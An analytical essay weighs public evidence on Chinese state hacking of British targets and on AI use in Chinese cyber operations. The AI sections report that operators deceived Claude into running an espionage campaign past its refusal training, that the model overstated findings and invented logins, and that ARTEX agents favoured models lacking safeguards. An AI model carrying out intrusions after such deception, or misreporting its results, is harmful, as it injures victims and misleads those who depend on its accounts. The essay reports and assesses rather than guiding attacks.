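Mao and Xiao also attributed different motives to Britain. Mao said that it wanted to hold back Chinese AI development in general, which would probably lead it to restrict Chinese AI companies and products. Xiao said that the West wanted to protect a military advantage. Western governments with that aim would probably try to limit Chinese hacking tools while keeping their own, but they might not object to a Chinese chatbot.

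### The case against naming a country

Mao had little time to argue, and Xiao used his to talk about Western conduct. The Chinese side has a better case than the one they made, and it doesn't depend on whether China hacks Britain.

China cannot now disprove the forecast that its hackers will be using AI routinely in 2028, and few people in London would believe a promise that they won't. Horne's claim about intent is even harder to answer, because it concerns what Chinese leaders want. Yet the accusation can do harm immediately. A British hospital might reject a Chinese supplier this year because of a forecast that nobody can check for two years, and the supplier would not get the contract back if the forecast proved wrong.

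Keeping the evidence secret makes the problem worse, because the NCSC could have published the same sentence whether it had an intercepted order or had only inferred China's intent. People who don't already trust the agency therefore have little reason to believe it. One reason for caution is the dossier on Iraq's weapons that the British government published in September 2002. It relied on intelligence the public could not examine, and the stockpiles it described did not exist.

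The NCSC also has an interest in the matter because it is part of GCHQ, which itself hacks foreign computer systems. A forecast that a state will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 would probably fit every state with a large intelligence service, including Britain, but it sounds like an accusation when applied to China. The NCSC could have given the same security advice without naming anyone.

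This is a good objection to how the NCSC presented its judgement, but a weaker one to its decision to warn. If an agency waited until it could publish proof, its warning would often come too late, because intruders might already be inside the systems it protects. Naming China also has some practical use. A power company that fears only criminals will concentrate on backups and quick recovery, while one that expects a patient foreign intelligence service has more reason to search its network for hidden intruders.

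The NCSC could answer much of the objection by publishing its confidence level and the kind of evidence behind it. Doing so would probably not expose any source.

The objection is weakest against the NCSC's ranking of China's current activity, because China can dispute individual cases where Britain and its allies have published details.

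## The public evidence on Chinese state hacking of British targets

Mao Ning's complaint about missing evidence is easiest to test against the NCSC's claim that China is currently the most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge Britain faces. Between March 2024 and October 2026 the British government or the NCSC publicly blamed Chinese hackers or companies at least six times. Their statements and American court documents together make a good case that Chinese companies with government links support large spying operations. They contain much less about what the hackers did inside British systems, and very little about sabotage.

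### How investigators work out who did it

Investigators usually start with the traces an intruder leaves behind, such as malware, login records and the addresses of the computers the intruder connected from. They compare these with traces from earlier break-ins. If two victims have the same unusual program on their machines, reporting to the same server, one group probably attacked both. Security companies give each group a label, and different companies often choose different ones. *UK Allies Warn of Cyber Threat from China's Integrity Technology Group* (Muncaster, 2026) lists Ethereal Panda and Red Juliett as other names for Flax Typhoon. A label describes a pattern of activity, so investigators can be confident that one group carried out ten break-ins without knowing who employs its members.

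The addresses and file fingerprints that agencies publish are the evidence outsiders can check best. Any organisation can search its own records for them, and a security company can compare them with what it has seen on its customers' networks. A match shows that an intruder used the same tools or servers, but not who the intruder was, because hackers copy, buy and steal each other's tools.

The servers themselves can lead back to a person, for instance through a payment or a careless login. Skilled hackers make this harder by routing their traffic through botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices, often home routers and cameras, that one operator controls remotely. In April 2026 the NCSC warned that hacking groups in China had shifted to such networks to hide their activity, and that Chinese security companies were building and maintaining them. If several groups share a botnet, finding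 one of its addresses in a victim's records no longer identifies a particular group.

Working patterns are weaker evidence. Hackers who start at 9am Beijing time and stop for Chinese public holidays may well be in China, but Singapore and Taiwan share that time zone, and a careful impostor could copy the schedule. The choice of targets can suggest a motive, though more than one government may want the same secrets.

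An intercepted conversation or an informant inside the group can settle the matter for the agency that has it, but outsiders see only the agency's conclusion. Court documents are more useful to outsiders because prosecutors have to put specific allegations before a judge, which makes a false claim riskier than in a press release. But suspects who stay in China are unlikely to stand trial, so defence lawyers rarely get to test the evidence.

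Agencies withhold some of what they know to protect their sources and to avoid alerting hackers, who will abandon a server if they read that investigators have found it. Victims may also want privacy, and fewer would ask the NCSC for help if they expected it to publicise their cases. These are good reasons for secrecy, but an agency with weak evidence could also cite them.

### Parliament and the Electoral Commission

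On 25 March 2024 the British government blamed Chinese state-affiliated hackers for two operations. In the UK government's *UK holds China state-affiliated organisations and individuals responsible for malicious cyber activity*, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that a Chinese state-affiliated entity had broken into the systems of the Electoral Commission, which oversees British elections, between 2021 and 2022. The NCSC also blamed the group APT31 for reconnaissance against members of Parliament in 2021. Most of the targets had been prominent critics of China. Parliament's security team spotted the activity and confirmed that the hackers had not got into any accounts.

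Britain sanctioned two men it called members of APT31, Zhao Guangzong and Ni Gaobin, and a front company, Wuhan Xiaoruizhi Science and Technology. It said all three worked for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The United States announced sanctions on all three the same day. The Chinese embassy in London called the British statement "completely unfounded" and "malicious slander", according to RUSI's *Western governments struggle to coordinate response to Chinese hacking* (2024).

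The announcement named the accused and gave the government's conclusions, with almost no supporting detail. It included no malware samples, no server addresses and no account of how investigators had traced either operation to China, although Lord Cameron, then Foreign Secretary, said it was important that other countries should "see the detail" of the threats.

It is unclear how certain the NCSC is that APT31 targeted the parliamentarians. The main text of the announcement calls it "almost certain", but the background notes call it "highly likely". The two terms stand for different probabilities on the British scale, so one of them is presumably a drafting error.

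Britain did not accuse the two men or the company of the Electoral Commission breach, and it named no other group, company or person as responsible. That breach succeeded, while the separate operation against lawmakers' email failed. Jamie MacColl, a cyber security researcher at RUSI, said the government had "conflated two separate issues" in a way that would confuse the public. The news coverage supports his point. DW's *US, UK accuse China-linked hackers of spy campaign* (2024) reported that the attacks had compromised parliamentary accounts, then two sentences later that the attempts on lawmakers' email had failed.

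Computer Weekly's *NCSC reaffirms guidance for those at risk of Chinese state hacking* reported that, according to the NCSC, China's possible uses for the Commission's data included large-scale espionage and the pursuit of dissidents in Britain, probably including activists from Hong Kong. That is a plausible motive but weak evidence of who broke in, since criminals and other governments also collect personal data.

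### The telecoms advisory of August 2025

Britain and its allies published much more about a campaign against critical organisations in government, telecommunications, transport, hotels and military infrastructure. On 27 August 2025 agencies from 13 countries released a technical advisory, and the NCSC summarised it in *UK and allies expose China-based technology companies for enabling global cyber campaign*. The campaign had begun by 2021 and partly overlapped with what security companies call Salt Typhoon.

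The agencies linked three Chinese companies to the campaign: Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong Information Technology and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie Network Technology. They said the stolen data could let Chinese intelligence services track people's communications and movements around the world. The targets make sense for that purpose, because telephone records show whom a person calls and roughly where the phone is, and hotel and transport records show where the person travels and stays.

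The advisory gave network managers technical details to look for, so they could check some of the agencies' claims themselves. But the NCSC described the British part of the campaign only as "a cluster of activity observed in the UK". It did not say how many organisations the hackers had broken into, or whether any was a telephone company.

British officials also described the companies' role inconsistently. In August Horne said they had "enabled" the campaign. In October he was due to say they had "conducted" it "on behalf of their host nation", according to advance extracts in The Independent's *China and Russia posing 'significant threat' to UK in cyberspace, NCSC warns* (2025). By December the government was linking them to "some of the activities" of the group. Horne's October wording was stronger than the NCSC's when it released the evidence, because carrying out a spying campaign goes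 further than selling tools for one.

### The sanctions of December 2025

The measures that China protested against in Beijing and London concerned two other companies, i-Soon and Integrity Technology Group (Integrity Tech). In the UK government's *UK clamps down on China-based companies for reckless and irresponsible activity* (2025), ministers accused i-Soon of targeting more than 80 government and private computer systems worldwide, and Integrity Tech of running a covert network and giving technical help to other attackers. The NCSC judged it "almost certain" that private Chinese companies of this kind support state-linked hacking.

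The British government said in its sanctions notice that Integrity Tech managed a botnet of more than 260,000 devices, which gave hackers unauthorised access to the data and systems of British public sector organisations, according to DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site. This is one of the clearest public claims that China-linked hackers got into British government systems. The government did not name the organisations or say what the hackers took.

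Guo Jiakun, the Chinese spokesperson, replied that China opposed "spreading disinformation out of political agenda". In the remarks that Guo and Li quoted, he did not discuss what i-Soon or Integrity Tech had done. He could have denied that either company worked for the Chinese government, a claim that reporters could have investigated.

### Integrity Tech: what an outsider can check

On 8 October 2026, less than four weeks before the annual review, the NCSC and nine other agencies from seven countries published a 58-page advisory on Integrity Tech. The NCSC helped write the advisory, and American court documents cover the same company, so Integrity Tech is a good case for seeing how much the public evidence shows.

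Integrity Tech is a well-known Beijing company. *International coalition seizes tools used by cyber firm behind Flax Typhoon* (Greig, 2026) reports that Cai Jingjing, a famous Chinese hacker, founded it in 2010. In China it is best known for cyber ranges, simulated networks where security staff practise attack and defence. Microsoft researchers publicly identified Flax Typhoon in 2023. In September 2024 American officials took over the botnet behind Flax Typhoon, and the NCSC and its allies named Integrity Tech as its operator.

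The FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), the advisory that the NCSC co-wrote, describes how the break-ins worked. The hackers first scanned for weak points with MicroScan, a tool that Muncaster reports has more than 1,300 scripts for testing websites for specific flaws. They got in through a flaw or by "password spraying", trying a few common passwords on many email accounts. They then installed ordinary virtual private network (VPN) software on the victim's machines to disguise their traffic. They used another program to trick the server that manages a network's accounts into sending login details, which let them return to a victim's mailbox whenever they liked.

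The same day, American officials seized seven internet domains used to run MicroScan and a second tool, FishHub, according to AsiaOne's *US announces effort to disrupt hacking infrastructure run by China's Integrity Tech* (2026). The case against the company depends on several separate claims, some of which outsiders can check much better than others.

| Claim | What governments published | What an outsider can check |
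|---|---|---|
| Hackers used these tools against real networks | Nearly 40 pages of technical traces | A good deal, by searching network records |
| People at Integrity Tech built and ran the tools | Allegations in American court documents | The allegations, but not most of the underlying records |
| The Chinese state was behind the hacking | Statements that the hackers were state-sponsored and that the company has government contracts | The company's own boasts of state funding, but not who ordered the hacking |
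| Hackers used the botnet to enter British public sector systems | A brief statement in the UK sanctions notice | Almost nothing |

The evidence linking the tools to Integrity Tech is fairly strong. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Vulnerability Scanning and Spear Phishing Tools* (2026) describes court-authorised seizures and unsealed documents alleging that hackers working for the company ran both tools. The FBI also recovered a database of victims' email. In some cases the hackers had set stolen data to open only from internet addresses in Xiamen, a Chinese port city. An impostor might fake a Chinese address during an attack, but would have little reason to lock everyone outside Xiamen out of the stolen files. The public still has to trust that the FBI found what it reported, but rejecting the whole account would mean believing that the FBI invented or badly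 misread evidence from several investigations and then presented it in court.

The evidence of a link to the state is weaker. Greig wrote that the Ministry of State Security had hired Integrity Tech to help with attacks. The Justice Department's announcement called the hackers "state-sponsored" and quoted an FBI official saying that China relies on contractors to expand its hacking. The fact offered alongside these conclusions was that Integrity Tech had contracts with the Chinese government. The advisory mentioned "links" to the government. A contract could be for a training range, which many governments buy. The targets are better evidence of a state customer. They included about 20 universities in Taiwan, along with police forces, government bodies and religious institutions in Southeast Asia. A criminal gang would probably not make much money from a religious institution's email.

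The evidence for a British link is weaker still, because neither the advisory's introduction nor Greig names a British victim. The introduction lists victims in the United States and organisations across Southeast Asia, Africa and North America, and Greig adds that the hackers scanned airports in Japan and Poland. The claim about British public bodies therefore depends mostly on what the government said in December 2025. It is plausible, since a botnet of that size could be used against almost any country, but outsiders cannot check it.

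Ten agencies from seven countries signed the advisory, but according to the advisory itself, the information came from FBI investigations. The NCSC presumably examined the evidence before signing and may have had intelligence of its own. Still, the signatures are much weaker confirmation than separate investigations by all seven countries would be.

### China's denials and the charge of politics

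Chinese officials tend to give the same reply whether or not the accuser has published evidence, so their denials give an outsider very little indication of whether an accusation is true. In August 2026 American agencies released the FBI's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory on a group that used the name QTFY for itself and its tools, and officials seized domains that the group allegedly used. The Global Times article *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks* (Feng, 2026) reports that Chinese spokesperson Lin Jian said the American statement "lacks evidence". The embassy had said much the same in March 2024, when Britain had published almost no technical evidence.

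The charge that attributions are political has more merit. Investigators can work out who was behind an operation, but ministers decide whether and when to say so, and whether to add sanctions. Britain made its March 2024 accusations years after the hacking. Public blame also has a diplomatic purpose. The University of Portsmouth's *China's UK election hack* describes explicit accusations as a strategy that Britain agreed with its allies to hold perpetrators more accountable. Beijing is right that an attribution is a political act, but this does not make it false. A government might also publicise a case because the evidence is unusually strong.

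Politics can also lead a government to keep quiet. In October 2025 British officials discovered that hackers had broken into the Foreign Office. Press reports blamed Storm-1849, a group that researchers have linked to China, and said the hackers might have taken tens of thousands of visa details. The trade minister, Chris Bryant, confirmed the hack but called the reporting "a bit more speculation than accurate", according to The Record. He passed up an obvious chance to blame China, perhaps because investigators didn't know who was responsible or because ministers did not want a quarrel with Beijing. Either reason would count against the view that Britain accuses China automatically.

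### China's accusations against the United States

China also says that countries accusing it of hacking have hacked Chinese targets. Its most serious recent case concerns the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's official time. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security announced that it had "solid evidence" against the National Security Agency (NSA), the US counterpart to GCHQ. Feng reports that Lin raised the case again in August 2026, saying that the NSA had attacked the centre and prepared the means to disrupt it, and that Washington had never responded.

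This accusation warrants as much caution as a British one. The ministry is an intelligence service accusing a rival, and its claim to have solid evidence is no stronger as proof than Horne's "we know". Technical traces that researchers in other countries could compare with their own records would be better evidence. Neither Washington's silence nor Mao's is an admission.

The accusation is nevertheless plausible. The NSA's work includes breaking into foreign systems, and a centre that other Chinese systems rely on for accurate time would be a valuable target. CYFIRMA's *CHINA CYBERSECURITY THREAT INTELLIGENCE REPORT* (2026) offers some outside support for the more general claim that foreign governments hack China, describing sustained activity against the country by several state-sponsored groups. CYFIRMA is a security company that sells this kind of intelligence, so it has some interest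 in making threats sound serious.

Lin said that the United States was preparing for "potential large-scale destructive operations". He inferred this intent from where the Americans had allegedly gained access, as Western agencies do with Chinese hackers in American infrastructure. If the evidence of access is equally good, the inference is as strong against the United States as it is against China. It is risky in both cases, because access can be used for spying as well as sabotage.

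China's accusations against Britain are much less specific. In June 2026, in reply to an espionage warning from MI5, the Chinese embassy called the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, "the real threat to peace-loving countries". That statement, in Global Times' *Chinese embassy spokesperson strongly condemns UK intelligence agency* (2026), did not identify a British operation. Britain openly acknowledges that it has its own hackers. It has published principles for its National Cyber Force, which carries out offensive operations, and claims to be the only country to have done so. The principles do not identify whose systems the force has entered.

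### Espionage and disruption

Mao's claim of an "absence of evidence" is wrong if it refers to all the public evidence about Chinese hacking. Governments have published technical traces, company names and court documents. Their accounts are consistent and describe commercial companies that supply tools and hidden networks to hackers whose targets would interest Chinese intelligence. She has a point if she meant that Britain has published little evidence about particular British victims.

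The evidence also supports the word "sustained" in the NCSC's phrase "sophisticated and sustained" better than it supports "sophisticated". The activity in the telecoms advisory went on for at least four years, and the hackers behind Flax Typhoon kept working after American officials took over their botnet in 2024. But most of the published methods are ordinary. The NCSC said the telecoms hackers had succeeded with well-known flaws that timely patches would have closed. The October 2026 advisory lists eight flaws, with reference numbers dating from 2014 to 2023. Skilled hackers have no reason to waste a secret method where an old one works, and their best operations may never come to light. Even so, an outsider could not conclude from these documents that China's hackers are more sophisticated than Russia's.

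There is much less evidence of disruption. The British cases involve stolen data, reconnaissance or unauthorised access, and the government did not report that a public service had stopped working in any of them. The Electoral Commission breach, for instance, did not affect voting or anyone's registration.

The public evidence on prepositioning comes mainly from the United States. In May 2023 the NCSC and its allies warned about Chinese state-sponsored activity in American infrastructure and said that hackers could use the same techniques anywhere. In early 2024 the NCSC and its allies described hackers who had persistent access to American systems. In October 2026 Chris Butera, a senior official at the US cyber defence agency CISA, said that Chinese government hackers were positioning themselves in infrastructure networks, including the systems that control physical equipment, so that they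 could disrupt them "at a future time of their choosing".

If Butera is right about the United States, Britain has good reason to worry, because it is a close American ally and uses much of the same equipment. But China might treat the two countries differently. The United States would probably be China's main opponent in a war over Taiwan, so China has a stronger motive to prepare attacks on power and transport systems there than in Britain.

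The telecoms campaign's activity in Britain is harder to classify. The agencies described its purpose as tracking people, which is espionage, but a hacker who can copy records from a telephone network may also be able to shut part of it down, and the NCSC has not said how deep the access went in Britain. None of the British statements describes Chinese hackers keeping access to the networks of a British power station or water company for later use. Horne's figure for state-linked infrastructure incidents may include such cases, but he has not said how many of them, if any, were Chinese.

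## The evidence on AI in Chinese cyber operations and the forecast for 2028

When Mao Ning called the British claims speculative on 4 November 2026, two American companies had already reported Chinese state-linked groups using AI in real break-ins. Anthropic had described one campaign a year earlier, and Microsoft a larger one two weeks earlier. These reports make the NCSC's forecast of routine AI use by 2028 look cautious. They provide much less support for Horne's claim that China intends to use AI against British infrastructure, because both groups seem to have been spying.

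### The campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, noticed that someone was using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. Over ten days it banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and passed information to the authorities.

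Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the operators deceived it about who they were and what the work was for. A person chose each target. Claude then examined the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and reported what it found. People approved the move from examining systems to breaking into them, the use of stolen logins to get further into a network, and the choice of data to take. Claude worked largely by itself between those approvals, and it sorted stolen data by its likely intelligence value. Anthropic found signs that the group later passed its access to other teams for longer operations.

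The company estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, and didn't define a unit of work. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, which puts the human share of the time between 1% and 14%. That share understates the operator's importance, because those minutes included the decision to attack. The estimate is good evidence that AI saved the group a lot of labour, but not that the group could have managed without skilled people.

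Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as by reporting logins that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully automatic attacks. The small number of confirmed successes fits that account, although Anthropic also cut the campaign short. A spy agency might still be satisfied with a few break-ins at major companies and government bodies, given how little work they took.

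Anthropic's evidence of AI's role in the campaign is much stronger than its evidence of China's role. The company could see what the operators asked for and what Claude did. But it named no victims, listed no server addresses or malware samples, and did not explain why it thought the Chinese state was behind the group, whereas the October 2026 advisory on Integrity Tech had nearly 40 pages of technical traces. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in its account, which advertised Claude's abilities and recommended AI for defence, though publishing it meant admitting that the company's safeguards had not stopped the group at first.

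### The ConnectWise attack

On 21 October 2026 Microsoft blamed a Chinese group it calls Storm-0940 for a supply-chain attack on ConnectWise, whose software other firms use to manage computer systems. In a supply-chain attack, hackers break into a supplier to reach its customers. The group used ARTEX, a program for AI-driven penetration testing. Penetration testing means breaking into a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission. ARTEX uses AI agents, which are models that take a series of actions towards a goal and adjust as they go.

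*Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reported that Storm-0940 had broken into organisations in government, defence, aerospace, finance, manufacturing, technology and energy since September. Microsoft said that most of the group's attempts had failed, but that the group had gained lasting, administrator-level access at many organisations. In several cases, the hackers gained this level of access less than three hours after first targeting the organisation.

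Accounts differ on how many tenants the hackers got into. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, quoted Microsoft researchers as saying that the group reached more than 2,250 tenants (customers' separate areas of a shared cloud service) at 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says the same attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants, which suggests that the hackers got into all of them. Microsoft's account is more likely to be right, because the attempts were on its own service and it said that most of the targeting had failed.

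The sign-in rate is also weak evidence of AI. It is little more than one attempt per tenant per minute, which ordinary scripts have managed for decades. The three-hour break-ins are better evidence, because an intruder has to interpret what it finds and choose what to try next, and people usually do this slowly.

Microsoft said that agents can work through nights, weekends and holidays and try several routes at once (Burke, 2026, *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*). Working around the clock would also deprive investigators of one clue to a group's location, because its activity would no longer match Beijing office hours.

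AsiaOne's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* (2026) quotes ConnectWise's chief executive as saying that a "China state-aligned group" appeared to be responsible. The chief executive relied on Microsoft's analysis as well as ConnectWise's own evidence, so the statement is only partly independent support. "State-aligned" is as loose as "state-linked" and leaves open whether officials gave the group orders.

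This case is more relevant to Horne's warning than the Claude campaign is, because the victims included energy companies. But Greig reported that after getting in, the hackers looked around, collected logins and tried to widen their access to gather more data. Spying is enough to explain all the reported behaviour, without assuming that the hackers also intended sabotage.

### A tool that anyone could download

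The FBI says a developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) gives the release date as August and reports that the developer is a Chinese cyber security engineer. The developer said ARTEX was for authorised testing, denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, and took it down on 8 October.

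Copies, altered versions and a paid edition of ARTEX stayed in circulation after its developer removed the program. By early November the security company Censys had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of a report in The Hacker News, gives a later count of 8,427 panels between June and late November, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some of these panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers rather than attackers.

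Many of the attackers had no obvious link to any government. One ARTEX campaign, which the FBI said was financially motivated, took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Amazon found several groups with links to China using ARTEX to steal customers' logins for AI models, then using those logins to run the AI that searched for more. Amazon called the groups "Chinese-nexus", a term that can cover criminals as well as state hackers, and this scheme looks more like crime.

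An investigator who finds traces of ARTEX on a victim's network therefore learns very little about who broke in. Microsoft must have had other reasons for naming Storm-0940. The developer's nationality doesn't help identify the intruder either, because anyone could download the program.

ARTEX also has no AI model of its own. Users connect it to one they choose, such as the American models Claude and GPT or the Chinese models DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. The FBI examined copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled and found that Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. It attributed their popularity to their balance of ability and low cost, and to the lack of visible safeguards when a user describes the work as penetration testing.

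This finding covers attackers of every kind, so it is evidence about the use of Chinese-made AI, not about the Chinese state. It also casts some doubt on the idea that Chinese hackers depend on American AI. GTG-1002 used an American model in 2025, but a group starting a similar operation in late 2026 could choose a Chinese model that was cheaper and refused fewer requests. Storm-0940's use of ARTEX does not by itself show whether it chose an American or a Chinese model.

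### Whether China is "best positioned"

Horne's claim that China is the state best positioned to use AI against British infrastructure resembles an earlier, more general judgement by the NCSC. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, said that "highly capable" states were almost certainly best placed to use AI in advanced cyber operations, because such operations needed money, expertise in both AI and hacking, and good data for training models. It also said there was a realistic possibility that these states had collected enough malware to train a model to write new malware that security filters would miss. China has a large AI industry and, in the NCSC's view, the most sophisticated hackers Britain faces, so it fits this description better than Russia or Iran.

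The two documented campaigns did not depend much on those advantages. GTG-1002 rented a commercial American model, and its own programming went into connecting the model to hacking tools that were mostly free. Storm-0940 used a program that anyone could download. A Russian or Iranian group could have done the same, and could also download DeepSeek.

China's advantage is probably greater in people and organisation. Contractors such as i-Soon and Integrity Tech already supply it with hacking tools and hidden networks, and they can add AI to operations they know how to run. A state with many experienced teams can also make more use of the access AI obtains. If AI agents break into a hundred networks in a month, people still have to decide which are worth keeping and how to stay in them unnoticed.

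China also has companies that can adapt powerful models or train new ones, which would matter if its hackers wanted a private system. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from May 2025, forecast that groups with this ability would be the best at using AI to find unknown software flaws. A spy agency with a private model would also avoid the account closures that ended GTG-1002's use of Claude.

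American models have the best publicly known results on hacking tests. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded without human help in every run they completed. The newer model's median cost was $168. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* notes that the institute had not planted a flaw for the models to find.

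The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. Progress has still been remarkably fast. In April, according to The Record, the institute was more measured about Anthropic's Mythos Preview than Security Minister Dan Jarvis was. By December the NCSC was responding to the institute's latest result with a post called *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

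A Chinese group that wanted those OpenAI models would have to deceive the company, buy access from an illegal reseller or steal it, and OpenAI might notice. The FBI's finding about DeepSeek suggests that many attackers would accept a weaker model to avoid that trouble. Test rankings of models are therefore a poor guide to which country's hackers will benefit most. If Chinese developers reach the level of the Zero Energy result before 2028 and publish the weights, hackers in China and everywhere else will gain a great deal.

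Horne's claim is plausible as a comparison with other hostile states. The best reason to believe it is that China has more skilled hackers and contractors who can use AI. Evidence that Chinese models are behind American ones would not refute the claim.

### The NCSC's warning of 24 November

Three weeks after the review came out, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents in which attackers had used programs like ARTEX. The NCSC said ARTEX was getting the most attention and named five other programs (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

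According to the NCSC, these programs had become a cheap way to attack when combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets a customer's software use a company's AI model, and the resellers sell access to it without permission. Martin's account of the warning mentions neither China nor Chinese-made models. The "open models" presumably include DeepSeek, given what the FBI had published eleven days earlier, but the phrase doesn't specify a country of origin.

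The warning seems at first to conflict with what officials had said on 3 November. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were finding far more flaws than before. Horne gave the example of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, whose developers had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. But experts had not yet seen a matching increase in how often attackers exploited flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a rise that had begun in September.

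Both statements can be true. The NCSC said on 24 November that these attacks exploited no new weaknesses, so attackers may have been using AI to find old, neglected ones while making little use of the new flaws that software makers were fixing. The review also covered the year to 31 August, which ended just before the rise began.

The size of the rise is unclear, because "marked" could describe ten extra incidents or several hundred. Some of it may also come from victims identifying AI attacks that they would once have reported as ordinary ones. The NCSC called these programs noisy, meaning they make so many attempts that defenders can easily spot them. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, notes that ARTEX sometimes leaves its own name in a victim's records.

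Good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen, but the agency warned that later programs might be quieter. Today's versions are noisy, which is a drawback for a state hacker who wants to stay hidden, so Storm-0940's willingness to use one suggests that it valued speed and reach more than secrecy.

### How the NCSC's earlier forecasts fared

The NCSC had published two earlier sets of forecasts about AI and hacking, in January 2024 and May 2025. Enough time has passed to check several of them.

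| Forecast | Published | Stated probability | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | January 2024 | Almost certain | Serious attacks rose at first, but AI's contribution is unknown |
| More advanced uses of AI will arrive before 2025 | January 2024 | Unlikely | Anthropic's case came in September 2025 |
| AI will help highly capable states only minimally in moving through a network | January 2024 | None | Too low |
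| AI tools will give more states and other groups the ability to break in | May 2025 | Highly likely | Came true in 2026 |
| AI will mostly improve existing methods | May 2025 | Highly likely | Correct so far |
| Fully automated advanced attacks will arrive by 2027 | May 2025 | Unlikely | People still choose targets and supervise |

The forecast about volume and impact is the hardest to judge, although the NCSC was most confident about it. The NCSC counted more than twice as many nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025 as in the year before, which is consistent with the forecast. But it has not said how many involved AI, and attacks can increase for many other reasons.

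In 2024 the NCSC wrote that a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks "will indicate" that attackers had learned to use AI effectively. This was a bad indicator, because by the same reasoning the fall to 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026 would mean that attackers had become worse at using AI, which hardly anyone at the NCSC would accept.

The NCSC's clearest error was underestimating how much AI would help attackers get from one machine to others in the same network, which is called lateral movement. In January 2024 it expected AI to give capable states "minimal uplift" in lateral movement over two years. Twenty months later, by Anthropic's account, Claude was doing most of that work for GTG-1002 once a person had approved it. The NCSC had also thought that high-quality training data would be crucial for sophisticated attacks, but GTG-1002 seems to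 have needed no special training data, because a general-purpose model was good enough. However, the NCSC had said that its forecast assumed no major breakthrough in AI, and that money and expertise might matter less as better models spread.

The NCSC's forecast that full automation was unlikely has held, but only narrowly. In May 2025 it wrote that skilled hackers would "need to remain in the loop" up to 2027. Four months later Anthropic detected a campaign in which people did perhaps 10 to 20% of the work. In December 2026 the FBI described a broader shift to "largely automated" attacks, though according to ThreatRoundup people were still picking the targets and supervising. The FBI also thought that ARTEX let people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations. If that is right, a person is still in the loop but no longer has to be very skilled. Even a clear miss would not discredit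 the forecast, because "unlikely" left a 25 to 35% chance of full automation.

The NCSC also expected skilled attackers to use AI by 2027 to work at a larger scale and avoid detection. It was right about scale, but the programs it described in November 2026 behaved in ways that made them easy to detect.

The NCSC has also been slow to anticipate more recent developments. According to RUSI's account of his June 2026 lecture, Horne said that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. By 24 November, the NCSC was describing something similar as already happening.

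This record is fairly good, and its errors mostly weaken Mao's complaint, since the NCSC tended to expect too little of AI. Some of the correct forecasts were easy to make, such as the May 2025 prediction that AI tools would spread. The forecasts are a reason to trust the NCSC on how AI will affect hacking. But neither set mentioned China or any other country, so they do not test its judgement about what the Chinese government wants.

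### What would confirm or refute the forecast for 2028

The forecast of routine AI use in pursuit of geopolitical goals will hold for China only if the hackers are linked to the state, AI does a substantial part of the work, the operations serve the state, and more than one or two groups use AI regularly. Storm-0940 appears to meet the first three conditions, and its campaign ran for weeks against hundreds of organisations. It is not yet clear whether Storm-0940 is typical.

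The best evidence would come from detailed investigations of Chinese groups in 2028. If governments and security companies described ten separate campaigns that year and found that the attackers had used AI for important work in seven or eight, the forecast would be right. If they found this in only one or two, it would look wrong, provided they had recovered enough of the attackers' tools to know. Seizures such as the one against Integrity Tech are especially useful because a contractor's own tools show what its staff use from day to day.

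The thefts of AI logins that Amazon described would not count unless they turned out to have served the Chinese government. A raw count of incidents involving ARTEX would be almost useless because so many different people use ARTEX.

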